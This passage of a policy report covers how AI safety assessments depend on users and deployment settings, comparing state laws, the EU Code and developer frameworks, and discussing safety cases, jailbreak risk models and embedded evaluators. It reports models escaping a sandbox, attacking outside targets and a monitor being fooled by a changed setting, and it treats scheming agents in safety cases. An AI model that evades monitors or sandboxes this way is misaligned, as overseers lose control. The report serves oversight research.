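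The participants' experience helps explain the result. People with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the right materials no more often, because the models frequently recommended the wrong ones, a mistake an expert might have noticed. Over the eight weeks, people with the models came to find them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most, perhaps because video shows manual tasks better than text does.

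### How help varies with expertise

A year later, Anthropic reported that in its chemistry tests, testers with more expertise got more capability out of Mythos 5. Chemical weapons specialists rated the model's help at or near the level of a specialist, while chemists from outside the field mostly rated it as moderate. Those chemists still did significantly better than the few who had only the internet.

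The two results seem compatible, but the studies differed in more than their users. Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models on practical work, mostly with undergraduates. Anthropic tested a much stronger model on written plans, and even its "non-experts" had doctorates. The 2025 trial is therefore not good evidence that a novice gets little help from Mythos 5. Only one task in that trial had enough successes to check whether previous biology experience affected how much the models helped. It made no detectable difference, but none of the participants had much experience.

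General microbiologists succeeded in Anthropic's exercise on protecting rice, where each team had an expert in using language models. This suggests that skill with the model can partly replace knowledge of the subject. Anthropic also says that the model's abilities "rapidly diminished" when users steered it poorly.

Medical trials suggest that the benefit of using a model doesn't simply rise with expertise. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Qualified doctors gained much less in the trials that *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) reviews. In one, 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. In another, GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors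 by 6.5 percentage points. The trials used different models and cases, so the comparison is rough. Students may gain most because they know enough to describe a case and judge a suggestion, but not enough to solve the case alone.

### What an expert test misses

If a developer tests a model with experts and then releases it to the public, the test can overstate the risk of deliberate misuse by novices, because experts may succeed at dangerous projects that novices could not complete. The test can also understate the risk of accidents, because experts catch model mistakes that novices would act on.

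Let $e$ be the share of answers that contain a dangerous mistake and $k$ the share of those mistakes that the user catches. The share of answers that leave the user relying on a dangerous mistake is

$$e \times (1 - k)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 2% of a model's answers contain a dangerous mistake, and that experts catch 90% of these mistakes while novices catch 10%. Experts would then rely on a dangerous mistake in 0.2% of answers and novices in 1.8%, nine times as often. Suppose also that, with the model's help, experts could complete some harmful project in 40% of attempts and novices in 5%. Testing only with experts would understate the novices' risk from mistakes ninefold and overstate their chance of completing the harmful project eightfold. No single correction for expertise could fix both estimates, so a developer needs to make them separately.

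There is some evidence that people without training miss mistakes. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The doctors' ratings clearly separated the better answers from the worse ones, while the laypeople rated all three models favourably. With so few raters, this result is only suggestive. In Anthropic's chemistry tests, Mythos 5 presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up. Testers could tell the difference only by recalculating them, which a novice usually can't do.

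Testing the model alone avoids having to choose users, but it would show only that 2% of answers contain mistakes, not how many of those mistakes users catch. It would also count a correct answer as a success even if the user misunderstood or ignored it, as many did in the UK medical trial.

Expert testers are a sensible choice for checking a claim that a model can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, because if their results overstate what novices can do, the error is on the safe side. A claim that the public can safely rely on the model's advice needs tests with people like its future users, including vulnerable people, rather than with experts.

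### Personal data and false claims

If safe advice depends on who is asking, a provider might want to know a lot about its users. The 14 facts in each of Kempermann and colleagues' profiles would be valuable to advertisers and thieves, and a leak may do the most harm to the people who would benefit most from tailored advice.

A tester can judge answers against invented profiles without data about real users. If an answer would be dangerous for a highly vulnerable person, the developer can change it for everyone, perhaps by adding a warning or having the model ask one question before it replies. Other users then get more caution than they need. Interviewing a user about their current problem also requires much less data than a permanent profile, and the provider doesn't have to keep the answers. Research on how vulnerable people really use chatbots is harder to do without personal data, though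 some users may be willing to donate their conversations.

Users can also lie to get a less cautious answer, for example by claiming to be a nurse. False claims of vulnerability are usually less dangerous, because they tend to produce more careful advice. A provider could therefore require proof only for claims that call for less caution, as vetted-access programmes do. This rule has exceptions, since a person who falsely reports severe pain may be trying to find out how to get strong drugs.

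True information can make answers worse too. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and nausea, but varied the patient's demographic details. The models' advice on urgency differed with the patient's gender. The study used only one set of symptoms, but *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) describes earlier findings that general-purpose models change their recommendations with a patient's race or sex. Those models also recommended less urgent care when the patient mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were nothing serious.

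Medical advice should change with age, pregnancy and existing illnesses, but usually not with a relative's guess. A developer that lets its model use personal information can test whether the model makes this distinction by changing one fact at a time and having doctors judge whether each change in the advice is justified.

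## What do laws and company policies require when the setting changes?

Whether a developer must repeat its safety tests for a new group of users depends on which rules apply and what triggers them. Some take effect when a model becomes more capable, others when someone outside the company first gets access, and a few when the users or safeguards change. The same change in deployment can therefore require a full assessment under one set of rules and none under another.

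### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, after amendments Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March to bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The two laws now have nearly the same text. Most of their duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

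Both laws concern catastrophic risk. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines such risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Bad medical advice that harms one user at a time falls outside this definition, however often it happens.

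Under New York's act, each large developer must publish and follow a plan, called a frontier AI framework. The plan must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its assessments and protections when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively".

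Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The wording doesn't make clear whether the developer must do a new assessment each quarter or only summarize those it has already done. The summaries go to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York and to the Office of Emergency Services in California. California lawmakers removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements, according to a State Assembly bill analysis.

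A large developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions, and summaries of the developer's catastrophic risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Providing the model to a first paying customer therefore counts as deployment, but use by staff or testing by an outside evaluator does not.

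Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, as Delaney and colleagues point out. A company that promises four weeks of testing before each release and stops after three has broken the law, while one that promises three days and completes them may not have, despite doing a seventh of the testing. The preamble to the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the law aims to increase transparency, and that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

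OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework, but it uses a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's SB 53. That document covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might circumvent oversight. A company that broke only its voluntary policy would probably not violate SB 53, unless it had also misled the public about its risks.

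An incident can show that an earlier assessment was wrong, but the state may not hear about it. New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. Most kinds of critical incident in New York's act involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would have to fit that exception to count as a critical incident.

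### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. These duties began to apply in August 2025, with enforcement scheduled to start a year later. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. It binds only companies that sign it, but others must satisfy the Act by other means.

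A signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give the AI Office a Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used", including any use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also explain why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that explanation invalid. This is close to a safety case with an expiry condition. Outside reviewers found that Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming lacked such a condition.

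The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think that the report's justification has been seriously undermined. Further training or new tools may have changed what the model can do, or people may be using it in materially different ways. If the change is deliberate, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's version of the commitment is to review at least every six months whether an update is needed, and to make revisions when new integrations increase risk.

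The Code reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. For a given risk, the developer may skip independent outside evaluation if the comparison meets these conditions:

- The earlier model has been through the full process with acceptable results, or was on the market before the Code appeared, and the developer knows enough about it.
- The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen.
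- The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

This rule uses an inherited bound, and its last condition addresses a weakness in such arguments. For example, to use Fable 5 as the reference model for Claude Opus 5's biological risk, Anthropic would have to show that Opus 5's lighter safeguards don't matter for a model with its abilities, and benchmark scores alone would not be enough.

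Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether EU law covers a model that a company uses only internally. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation, also indicates that a developer's own model is not on the market if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. On this reading, a company could use a powerful model in its laboratory for years without having to give anyone a Model Report.

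The argument that the EU rules cover internal use starts with the Act's requirement to assess risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale. The Code defines "use" to include the signatory's own use. The Code also requires signatories to consider whether a model could automate AI research, and to protect against models that sabotage the company or copy themselves out of it. These risks can arise before any customer has access. Delaney and colleagues conclude that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use but that their application is "less clear-cut" than in the two states.

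The dispute matters most for a model that is never sold, because a developer that plans a release must describe earlier internal use in its Model Report anyway. The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in is one example. The exemption is harder to apply to a coding agent that writes much of a company's commercial software, because the company might be unable to provide its product without the agent.

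### OpenAI's capability levels

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, defines two levels of dangerous capability. A High model could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while a Critical model could create new ones with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

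Some duties apply before release at the High level too. OpenAI requires security controls while it develops a High model. If the model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. It sets no such condition for a model that is High only in biology or in speeding up AI research.

Besides new models, OpenAI's list of what needs assessment includes agents used only inside the company, if they substantially advance what AI can do, and upgrades that turn out much more capable than expected. It also includes a significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions, such as new features, fine-tuning access or published weights, if the change makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable".

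A change of users isn't among the examples, but it should often count. OpenAI accepts "trust-based access" as one argument for a safeguard, meaning that the people who get the model won't use it to cause the harm. That argument fails once strangers can sign up, even if every test score stays the same.

OpenAI may also loosen its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the competitor. New York's law is stricter about such comparisons. It excludes risk from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't itself a general-purpose AI model.

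### The Astra designation

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model, Astra. The company confirmed the level on September 1, the first time it had given any model that designation. In one test, Astra had broken out of a browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It had also found and used two unknown vulnerabilities during a test meant to involve only known ones.

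OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI continued smaller work under stricter controls after its two-week pause and restarted its largest run on August 28. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The framework left the Critical standard to be written later, so outsiders could not use it to check whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

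OpenAI treated the danger from malicious users separately from the danger of Astra itself taking harmful actions, which also arises during development. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers at first, and it made the model refuse more requests from accounts it considered risky. If an action is suspected to be unauthorised, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review it and continue, but a task run through the API stops.

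Some of the evidence for release came from a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, a large improvement on a failure OpenAI already knew about. But in UK AISI's later experiment, Astra tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task in 32% of runs. The two tests measured different behaviour, and Astra's result in OpenAI's test did not predict its result in UK AISI's.

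A rule based on capability also depends on someone measuring the capability correctly and in time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model behind the July break-in because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. It announced a rewrite only on August 18, after its warning about Astra. The September designation still used the 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI plans for the revision to cover safeguards across training and deployment and to take more account of the environments models operate in.

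### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) requires a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and another for any later version that has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. The company also says that small private deployments may pose less risk. This is reasonable for misuse, since fewer people can attempt it, but a single agent with access to Chrome's update system could do great damage in a deployment of any size. The framework also describes possible mitigations for high-stakes internal deployments where a model might undermine human control.

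Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 24, 2026) calls for new analysis when a model is significantly more capable than those the company has already assessed. This avoids repeating expensive work for every small upgrade and fits Anthropic's practice of comparing each model with an earlier one. But a change of users does not make a model more capable, so it does not trigger new analysis under this rule.

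Anthropic has sometimes done more than this trigger requires. For Fable 5, for instance, it added an analysis of other AI companies and governments in response to new users. That was sensible, but a customer who expects the company to do the same again is relying on its judgement more than on the capability rule.

### The White House deadlines

Six companies also made voluntary commitments to the US government when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. (The administration calls all AI "super intelligence.") In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

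The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Minimum standards could fill the largest gap in the state laws if they require companies to take specific actions as well as write documents. The announced deadlines are fixed dates, so a change of setting doesn't trigger them. For example, an auditor might find nothing wrong with a model in January, before the company opens it to the public in February.

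### One unchanged model, two moves

Suppose a developer has assessed a coding assistant for use by its own staff. It could then release the assistant to the public with the same weights, or it could first sell it to 20 vetted companies, complete whatever the rules require for that, and release it to the public six months later. The rules for the public release differ greatly between these two routes.

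| Rules | Staff directly to the public | Vetted companies to the public |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | A public report that summarises the risk assessments | Probably nothing new, unless the developer considers the model substantially modified |
| EU Code | A full assessment and a Model Report | An updated report if the change in use seriously undermines the old justification |
| OpenAI | Capability tests and, if the model is High or Critical, a review of safeguards | A new assessment if the old reports no longer reasonably apply |
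| Google DeepMind | A risk assessment | No new assessment on the basis of capability |
| Anthropic | No new analysis on the basis of capability, if it has already assessed the model | The same |

Even on the direct route, the state laws require a new report rather than new tests. The developer must review its assessments as its own plan describes, and under a weak plan it might be able to reuse the assessment it made for staff use. The EU Code and OpenAI's framework are stricter because they require the developer to consider the risks of the release itself.

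The second route leaves a larger gap. The first sale to a vetted company counts as deployment in California and New York, so the public report is due when the assistant has only 20 customers. Opening it to the public later could enormously increase the number of harmful requests without requiring another report. A developer could close this gap by stating in its plan that a move to public access counts as a substantial modification, since both states let developers set their own criteria. Widening access in stages is usually good practice, but it would be unfortunate if it also let a company avoid a second review.

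As written, the EU Code handles a change of setting best, because a material change in use can require an update even when the model stays the same. Signatories must also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose in advance, which can include changes in user access. But the developer is the first to judge whether a change is material, and it makes that judgement when it wants to release the product.

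### Cost, delay and gaps

Developers object that safety requirements are expensive and cause delays. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the controls it introduced after the July incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) calls the extra computing power for monitoring a "severe efficiency tax" and predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents. OpenAI addresses part of the problem by varying its requirements with the level of risk.

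These costs come mainly from isolating and monitoring models, which OpenAI chose to do after a real break-in. They are weaker evidence against the state laws, because a quarterly summary of work a company has already done should cost very little by comparison. Vague duties are a better reason to object, because a company can't budget for a rule if it doesn't know what would satisfy it. When Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she wrote that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

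Critics think the requirements are too weak. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, welcomes its attention to misaligned models inside the company but objects that the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. Without one, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same jailbreak results show that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the framework would not settle who was right.

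Penalties are also small. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies these duties cover, which have $500 million in revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. California's lawmakers cut their maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Delaying a release by a few weeks could easily cost a company more than the fine, so these penalties alone give it little reason to wait. The US government's June export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was far more costly for Anthropic, but it followed no published test that a developer could have prepared for.

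## How can a safety claim be written so that a release decision can rely on it?

Most rules on AI releases leave the developer to judge whether a change of setting undermines an old assessment. Outsiders can check that judgement more easily if the developer has written down in advance what the assessment assumes. The developer does this by describing the system and its boundary, then listing the assumptions about everything outside that boundary. For each assumption, the developer records the evidence for it, a sign that it has failed, and who must then act and by when.

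For example, a company might assume that only its employees can use a coding agent. Its evidence is the list of accounts. A login from an unknown device is a sign that the assumption has failed, and the security team then has an hour to close the account.

### RobotCorp draws a boundary

Barrett and colleagues tried much of this in a 12-week exercise about RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming relied on Google's own oversight and allowed far more damage than RobotCorp could accept. Outside reviewers took "severe harm" in that case to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limits are a loss of $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty.

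RobotCorp therefore needs its own claim that its coding agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. A robot can run faulty code for years after the agent writes it, so the company counts harm over the lifetime of its products.

The description of the system and its surroundings, or "system-in-context", states what the company assures, what it relies on without assuring, and how the system may change while the claim is in force. RobotCorp's looks like this:

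| Part of the description | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Inside the boundary | Gemini 2.5 with RobotCorp's own software and permissions around it, the checks on the code it writes, protections in the robots, and security monitoring of the company's other systems |
| Relied on but not assured | The base Gemini 2.5 agent as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's corporate functions, laws and regulators, and the person who makes the decision |
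| Left to separate safety cases | Harm from malicious people and from the agent's honest mistakes |

RobotCorp makes safety claims about its configured agent but not about the underlying model. It can test what the agent does to the company's code and take away the agent's permissions, but it can't inspect how Google trained the model or promise that the model has no hidden aims. It therefore assumes that the model is misaligned and asks whether its own controls would still prevent harm.

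A company can also set the scope of a safety case to leave out awkward problems. The team compared the RobotCorp case with British guidance on dishonest employees and found that the case did not cover an agent that helps a malicious outsider or influences the staff. These harms involve both a person and a model, so they could be left out of both RobotCorp's case on scheming and its separate case on misuse.

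### Evidence, warning signs and deadlines

RobotCorp's first draft assumed, following Google DeepMind, that oversight which works on people also works on AI. The team withdrew this assumption because no measurement could have shown it to be wrong. They proposed instead to plant harmful changes in the code and measure what share the company's checks catch before the changes enter the product. The checks have to work against an imagined attacker who programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes.

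The most complete entry concerns the agent's configuration. RobotCorp assumes that the agent it runs is the agent it tested. Its evidence is a record of the model version, surrounding software and permissions, with test results for every update. If any of these changes, the agent can only propose code changes, not add them to the product, until the new configuration passes the tests. Moving from Gemini 2.5 to a later version would therefore slow the company's work for a while, but the company would not be relying on outdated tests.

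The agent may become more capable without any change in its configuration as it accumulates context and becomes familiar with the code and its reviewers. This trigger would not prompt a retest in that case, so RobotCorp would need to repeat the tests at fixed intervals as well as after updates.

If the company confirms that the agent is scheming, it suspends the agent and removes everything the agent has contributed since the last clean check. It plans to measure how long this response takes by raising a real alarm. Suspending the agent doesn't fix robots that customers already have, so the company also audits the versions it has shipped and recalls products if the audit fails.

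RobotCorp has not yet gathered most of the evidence it needs. The 1 in 10,000 limit is also less solid than it looks. The company divides it between malicious people, honest mistakes and scheming:

$$\frac{1}{20{,}000}+\frac{1}{40{,}000}+\frac{1}{40{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The sum is correct, but Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody derived the total. The draft also assigns the whole allowance for scheming to harm through product code, which leaves none for harm from an agent that attacks the company's own systems. Because so much was missing, the team changed the decision. RobotCorp's head of product development would decide only whether to pay for the controls and evidence, and the decision on whether to deploy the agent would come later.

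### Safety elements out of context

RobotCorp would have had less to do if Google had supplied a list of conditions under which customers can safely build its model into their products. Suppliers of car parts already do this. Part 10 of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers these parts, which it calls safety elements out of context.

The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, a German industry association, explains how this works for software. The supplier makes assumptions about what the car will require of the part and the conditions the part will run in. It builds the part to fit those assumptions, writes a safety case for it, and lists the assumptions in a safety manual. Whoever installs the part must confirm that the assumed requirements match the actual car's and that the car meets the conditions. If not, the installer has to add other protections or choose a different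 part.

A steering lock, for example, must never engage while the car is moving, and its software depends on a speed reading from another computer in the car. A supplier that sold this software separately would have to state in the manual that the reading must be reliable, and each car maker would have to check that its own car provides such a reading. The supplier can't make that check for them, however well it tests the lock.

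In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues write each condition as a contract. The supplier of a part guarantees some behaviour if the part's surroundings meet certain assumptions. Some contracts must hold everywhere and others only in particular settings. An AI provider could similarly guarantee all customers advance notice of model changes, but guarantee a low rate of harmful answers only to customers who keep its classifiers on. When an assumption fails, the installer can sometimes put an adapter around the part instead of replacing it, much as a business can put its own filter around a model.

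Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply the equivalent of a safety manual. It would include the conditions of use, the known ways the model fails, and capability results for an identified configuration. A customer could then start from the developer's tests and concentrate on its own tools, permissions and users.

### Where the comparison with car parts fails

When a business builds on another company's model, that model may change without notice. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason the usual methods don't fit AI, since a car maker can keep installing the part it tested. The business can ask for a fixed version in its contract, but the provider may still alter the safeguards around that version, as Anthropic did two days after releasing Fable 5. The contract would have to cover both the version and its safeguards, and the business would need to run its own regular tests to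 detect unannounced changes.

Models also have abilities the customer doesn't want. Car software often includes functions a particular car doesn't need, and according to ZVEI, ISO 26262 accepts this if the installer can make sure they stay switched off. A shop doesn't need a chatbot that can write malware, but the shop can't switch that ability off. Refusals and classifiers only make it harder to access. The provider also can't list every unwanted ability in a manual, because developers discover some only after training or release.

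The comparison works best for a fixed version of a model in a narrow product whose tools and users the customer controls. It works worst for a public chatbot, where no installer confirms the conditions of use and some users will break them on purpose. The provider then needs to know how much effort it takes to break them.

### Turning red-team effort into an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer could make this calculation. It considers an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

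Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that such a project would involve. The developer then pays a red team to attack the safeguards and try to get useful answers to these requests. It records how long each member takes to get one answer, two answers, and so on. Constant bans would make the results erratic, so the developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts. Instead, it tells testers when a ban would have happened and adds to their recorded time however long a separate team needed to get a new account.

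The safeguards delay the attacker. Suppose that an attacker without this obstacle would make $Q$ requests a day, and that getting $r$ answers past the safeguards takes an extra time $E(r)$. If $p_0(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$ without safeguards and $p_1(t)$ is the chance with them, then

$$p_1\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_0\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many will have given up by then. If $a$ people a year attempt the project, $D$ is the damage from one success, and $f(t)$ describes how long attackers are willing to spend, the yearly risk is

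$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50 people a year start such a project and that those who finish have a 10% chance of success. They need 100 answers, and an unprotected assistant gives them five a day, so this takes 20 days. Getting those answers past the safeguards takes another 80 days.

| Situation | Days to finish | Attackers who last that long | Expected successes a year |
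|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 200 | 2% | 0.1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 40% | 2 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 100 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Assistant after a universal jailbreak | About 20 | 40% | 2 |

With safeguards, the assistant adds 0.15 successes a year to the 0.1 that would have happened anyway. If the developer's limit is an extra 0.5 a year, it can release the assistant.

The result depends on the red team being at least as good as the attackers. The developer therefore hires people with a record of defeating safeguards, pays them a bonus for succeeding, and excludes anyone who owns shares in the company. Evidence for how long attackers would persist is harder to find, and the estimate relies on specialists' judgement. If 20% of attackers, rather than 5%, would last 100 days, the assistant would add 0.9 successes a year and exceed the limit, with no change in the red team's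 results.

### What the one-month deadline does

After release, far more people try to bypass the safeguards. If one of them finds a universal jailbreak and publishes it, no attacker needs to do the 80 days of extra work anymore. The pre-release estimate is then out of date, even if it was correct when it was made.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the red team keeps working while the assistant is in use. Its members search social media and black markets for new jailbreaks, as attackers would. If their results indicate that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

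A month is short enough only if harm takes longer to arrive. In the paper's simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the risk crosses the limit three months later, because the novices' projects take a long time. The developer needs

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{repair}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

With three months until the limit and one month for repairs, the developer has up to two months to notice the jailbreak. If it takes ten weeks to notice, it will miss the limit even if it finishes the repairs within a month.

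The paper calls the month arbitrary and its risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It leaves open what to do about attacks that take only a few days. The simulation also assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't attract new attackers, which seems optimistic. If ten times as many people started projects after hearing about the jailbreak, the risk would cross the limit sooner. A developer that borrows this method should set its own deadline based on the fastest serious harm it is worried about.

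### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a model first to its own staff, then to vetted users, then to the public, and decides at each step whether to continue. A problem at an early stage affects fewer people, and the developer can collect evidence for the next decision.

Internal use shows how the model behaves on long tasks with real tools, and whether the company's monitoring detects when the model exceeds its permissions. The company can also practise shutting the model down. It can't learn from internal use how well the safeguards resist attack, because its employees have no reason to attack them.

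Vetted users bring unfamiliar code, different security arrangements and problems that the developer's engineers never thought of. Their use can show how much a professional achieves with the model and whether outside organisations keep their accounts secure. But security companies used Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity classifiers, so their experience couldn't show how well those classifiers would work on Fable 5.

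The developer has to fill that gap before the public release by paying skilled people to attack the public version. It can also first open the model to a small random share of public applicants. Unlike vetted users, these applicants would resemble the rest of the public, so they could reveal common misunderstandings and false alarms. A small group would still miss rare failures and might not include the most determined attackers.

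The table applies the method to the coding assistant from the start of this report, as it moves through the three stages. The deadlines are invented.

| Stage | Assumption | Evidence | Sign of failure | Who acts, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The monitor sees everything the assistant does | Testers try to hide activity from it | Computer logs show a run that the monitor missed | The head of security pauses the assistant within 30 minutes |
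| Vetted users | Only approved people use each account | Login records and a simulated theft | A login from a new place, or an attack on a system the customer has no permission to test | The customer closes the account within an hour, or the provider does |
| Public | Defeating the safeguards takes longer than most attackers will spend | Hired attackers' hours on the public version | A jailbreak that works for many tasks | The head of safeguards restricts risky requests the same day |
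| All three | The system in use is the one that the developer tested | A record of the model, tools and safeguards | Any change to them | The release manager restores the tested version within a day |

The time limit in the public row is a day rather than a month because an attack on a computer can take hours. The public claim needs new evidence because neither earlier stage measured how long the public safeguards would last. If the evidence cell is still empty on the planned release date, the developer has no basis for the public claim, even if the first two stages went well.

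### Who can check the assumptions

Someone with the right access needs to check each assumption behind a safety claim. A customer can check who uses its accounts, and outside testers can attack the public safeguards through an ordinary subscription. Only people with access to the developer's internal systems can check whether the developer's monitor misses anything.

METR did such a check at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's monitoring of its internal agents. According to GovAI, METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the monitor was much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider who could only send prompts to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

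In September 2026, GovAI proposed making such work routine through embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's and usually work in the developer's offices. It recommends that they cover at least three areas of internal use:

- **Monitoring:** whether it covers the important activity of agents, detects harmful behaviour, and leads to a proper review.
- **Security controls and permissions:** what restrictions apply to agents, and whether the agents can get around them.
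- **Alignment:** whether models behave as intended throughout their development and use, and whether current training methods are likely to work on stronger models.

The evaluators would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious unresolved problems would go to the board or another oversight body. These terms settle in advance who looks for signs of failure and who must act on them, which are two of the entries in the table above.

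Such access has been limited so far. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They couldn't question the model involved or directly examine data from the relevant infrastructure, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators.

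Developers worry about trade secrets. GovAI would protect these by having evaluators use company-owned devices, work under supervision and wait before joining a competitor. GovAI also suggests that contracts could let developers withdraw before the evaluators publish. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company leave whenever the findings were bad. If a developer uses such a clause, the public should at least learn that it did.

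Embedded assessments of internal use also do not check assumptions about customers and the public. Lee and colleagues propose a broader system: a government body or accredited organisation checks each safety case, and a registry stores the approved versions. An inspector could then compare the assumptions for the vetted release with those for the public release to see what the developer had changed.

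### False assurance

Even with outside checks, the developer usually writes the safety argument, and it wants to release the product. Buhl and colleagues report that critics in other industries warn of false assurance and argue that a good safety case is very hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

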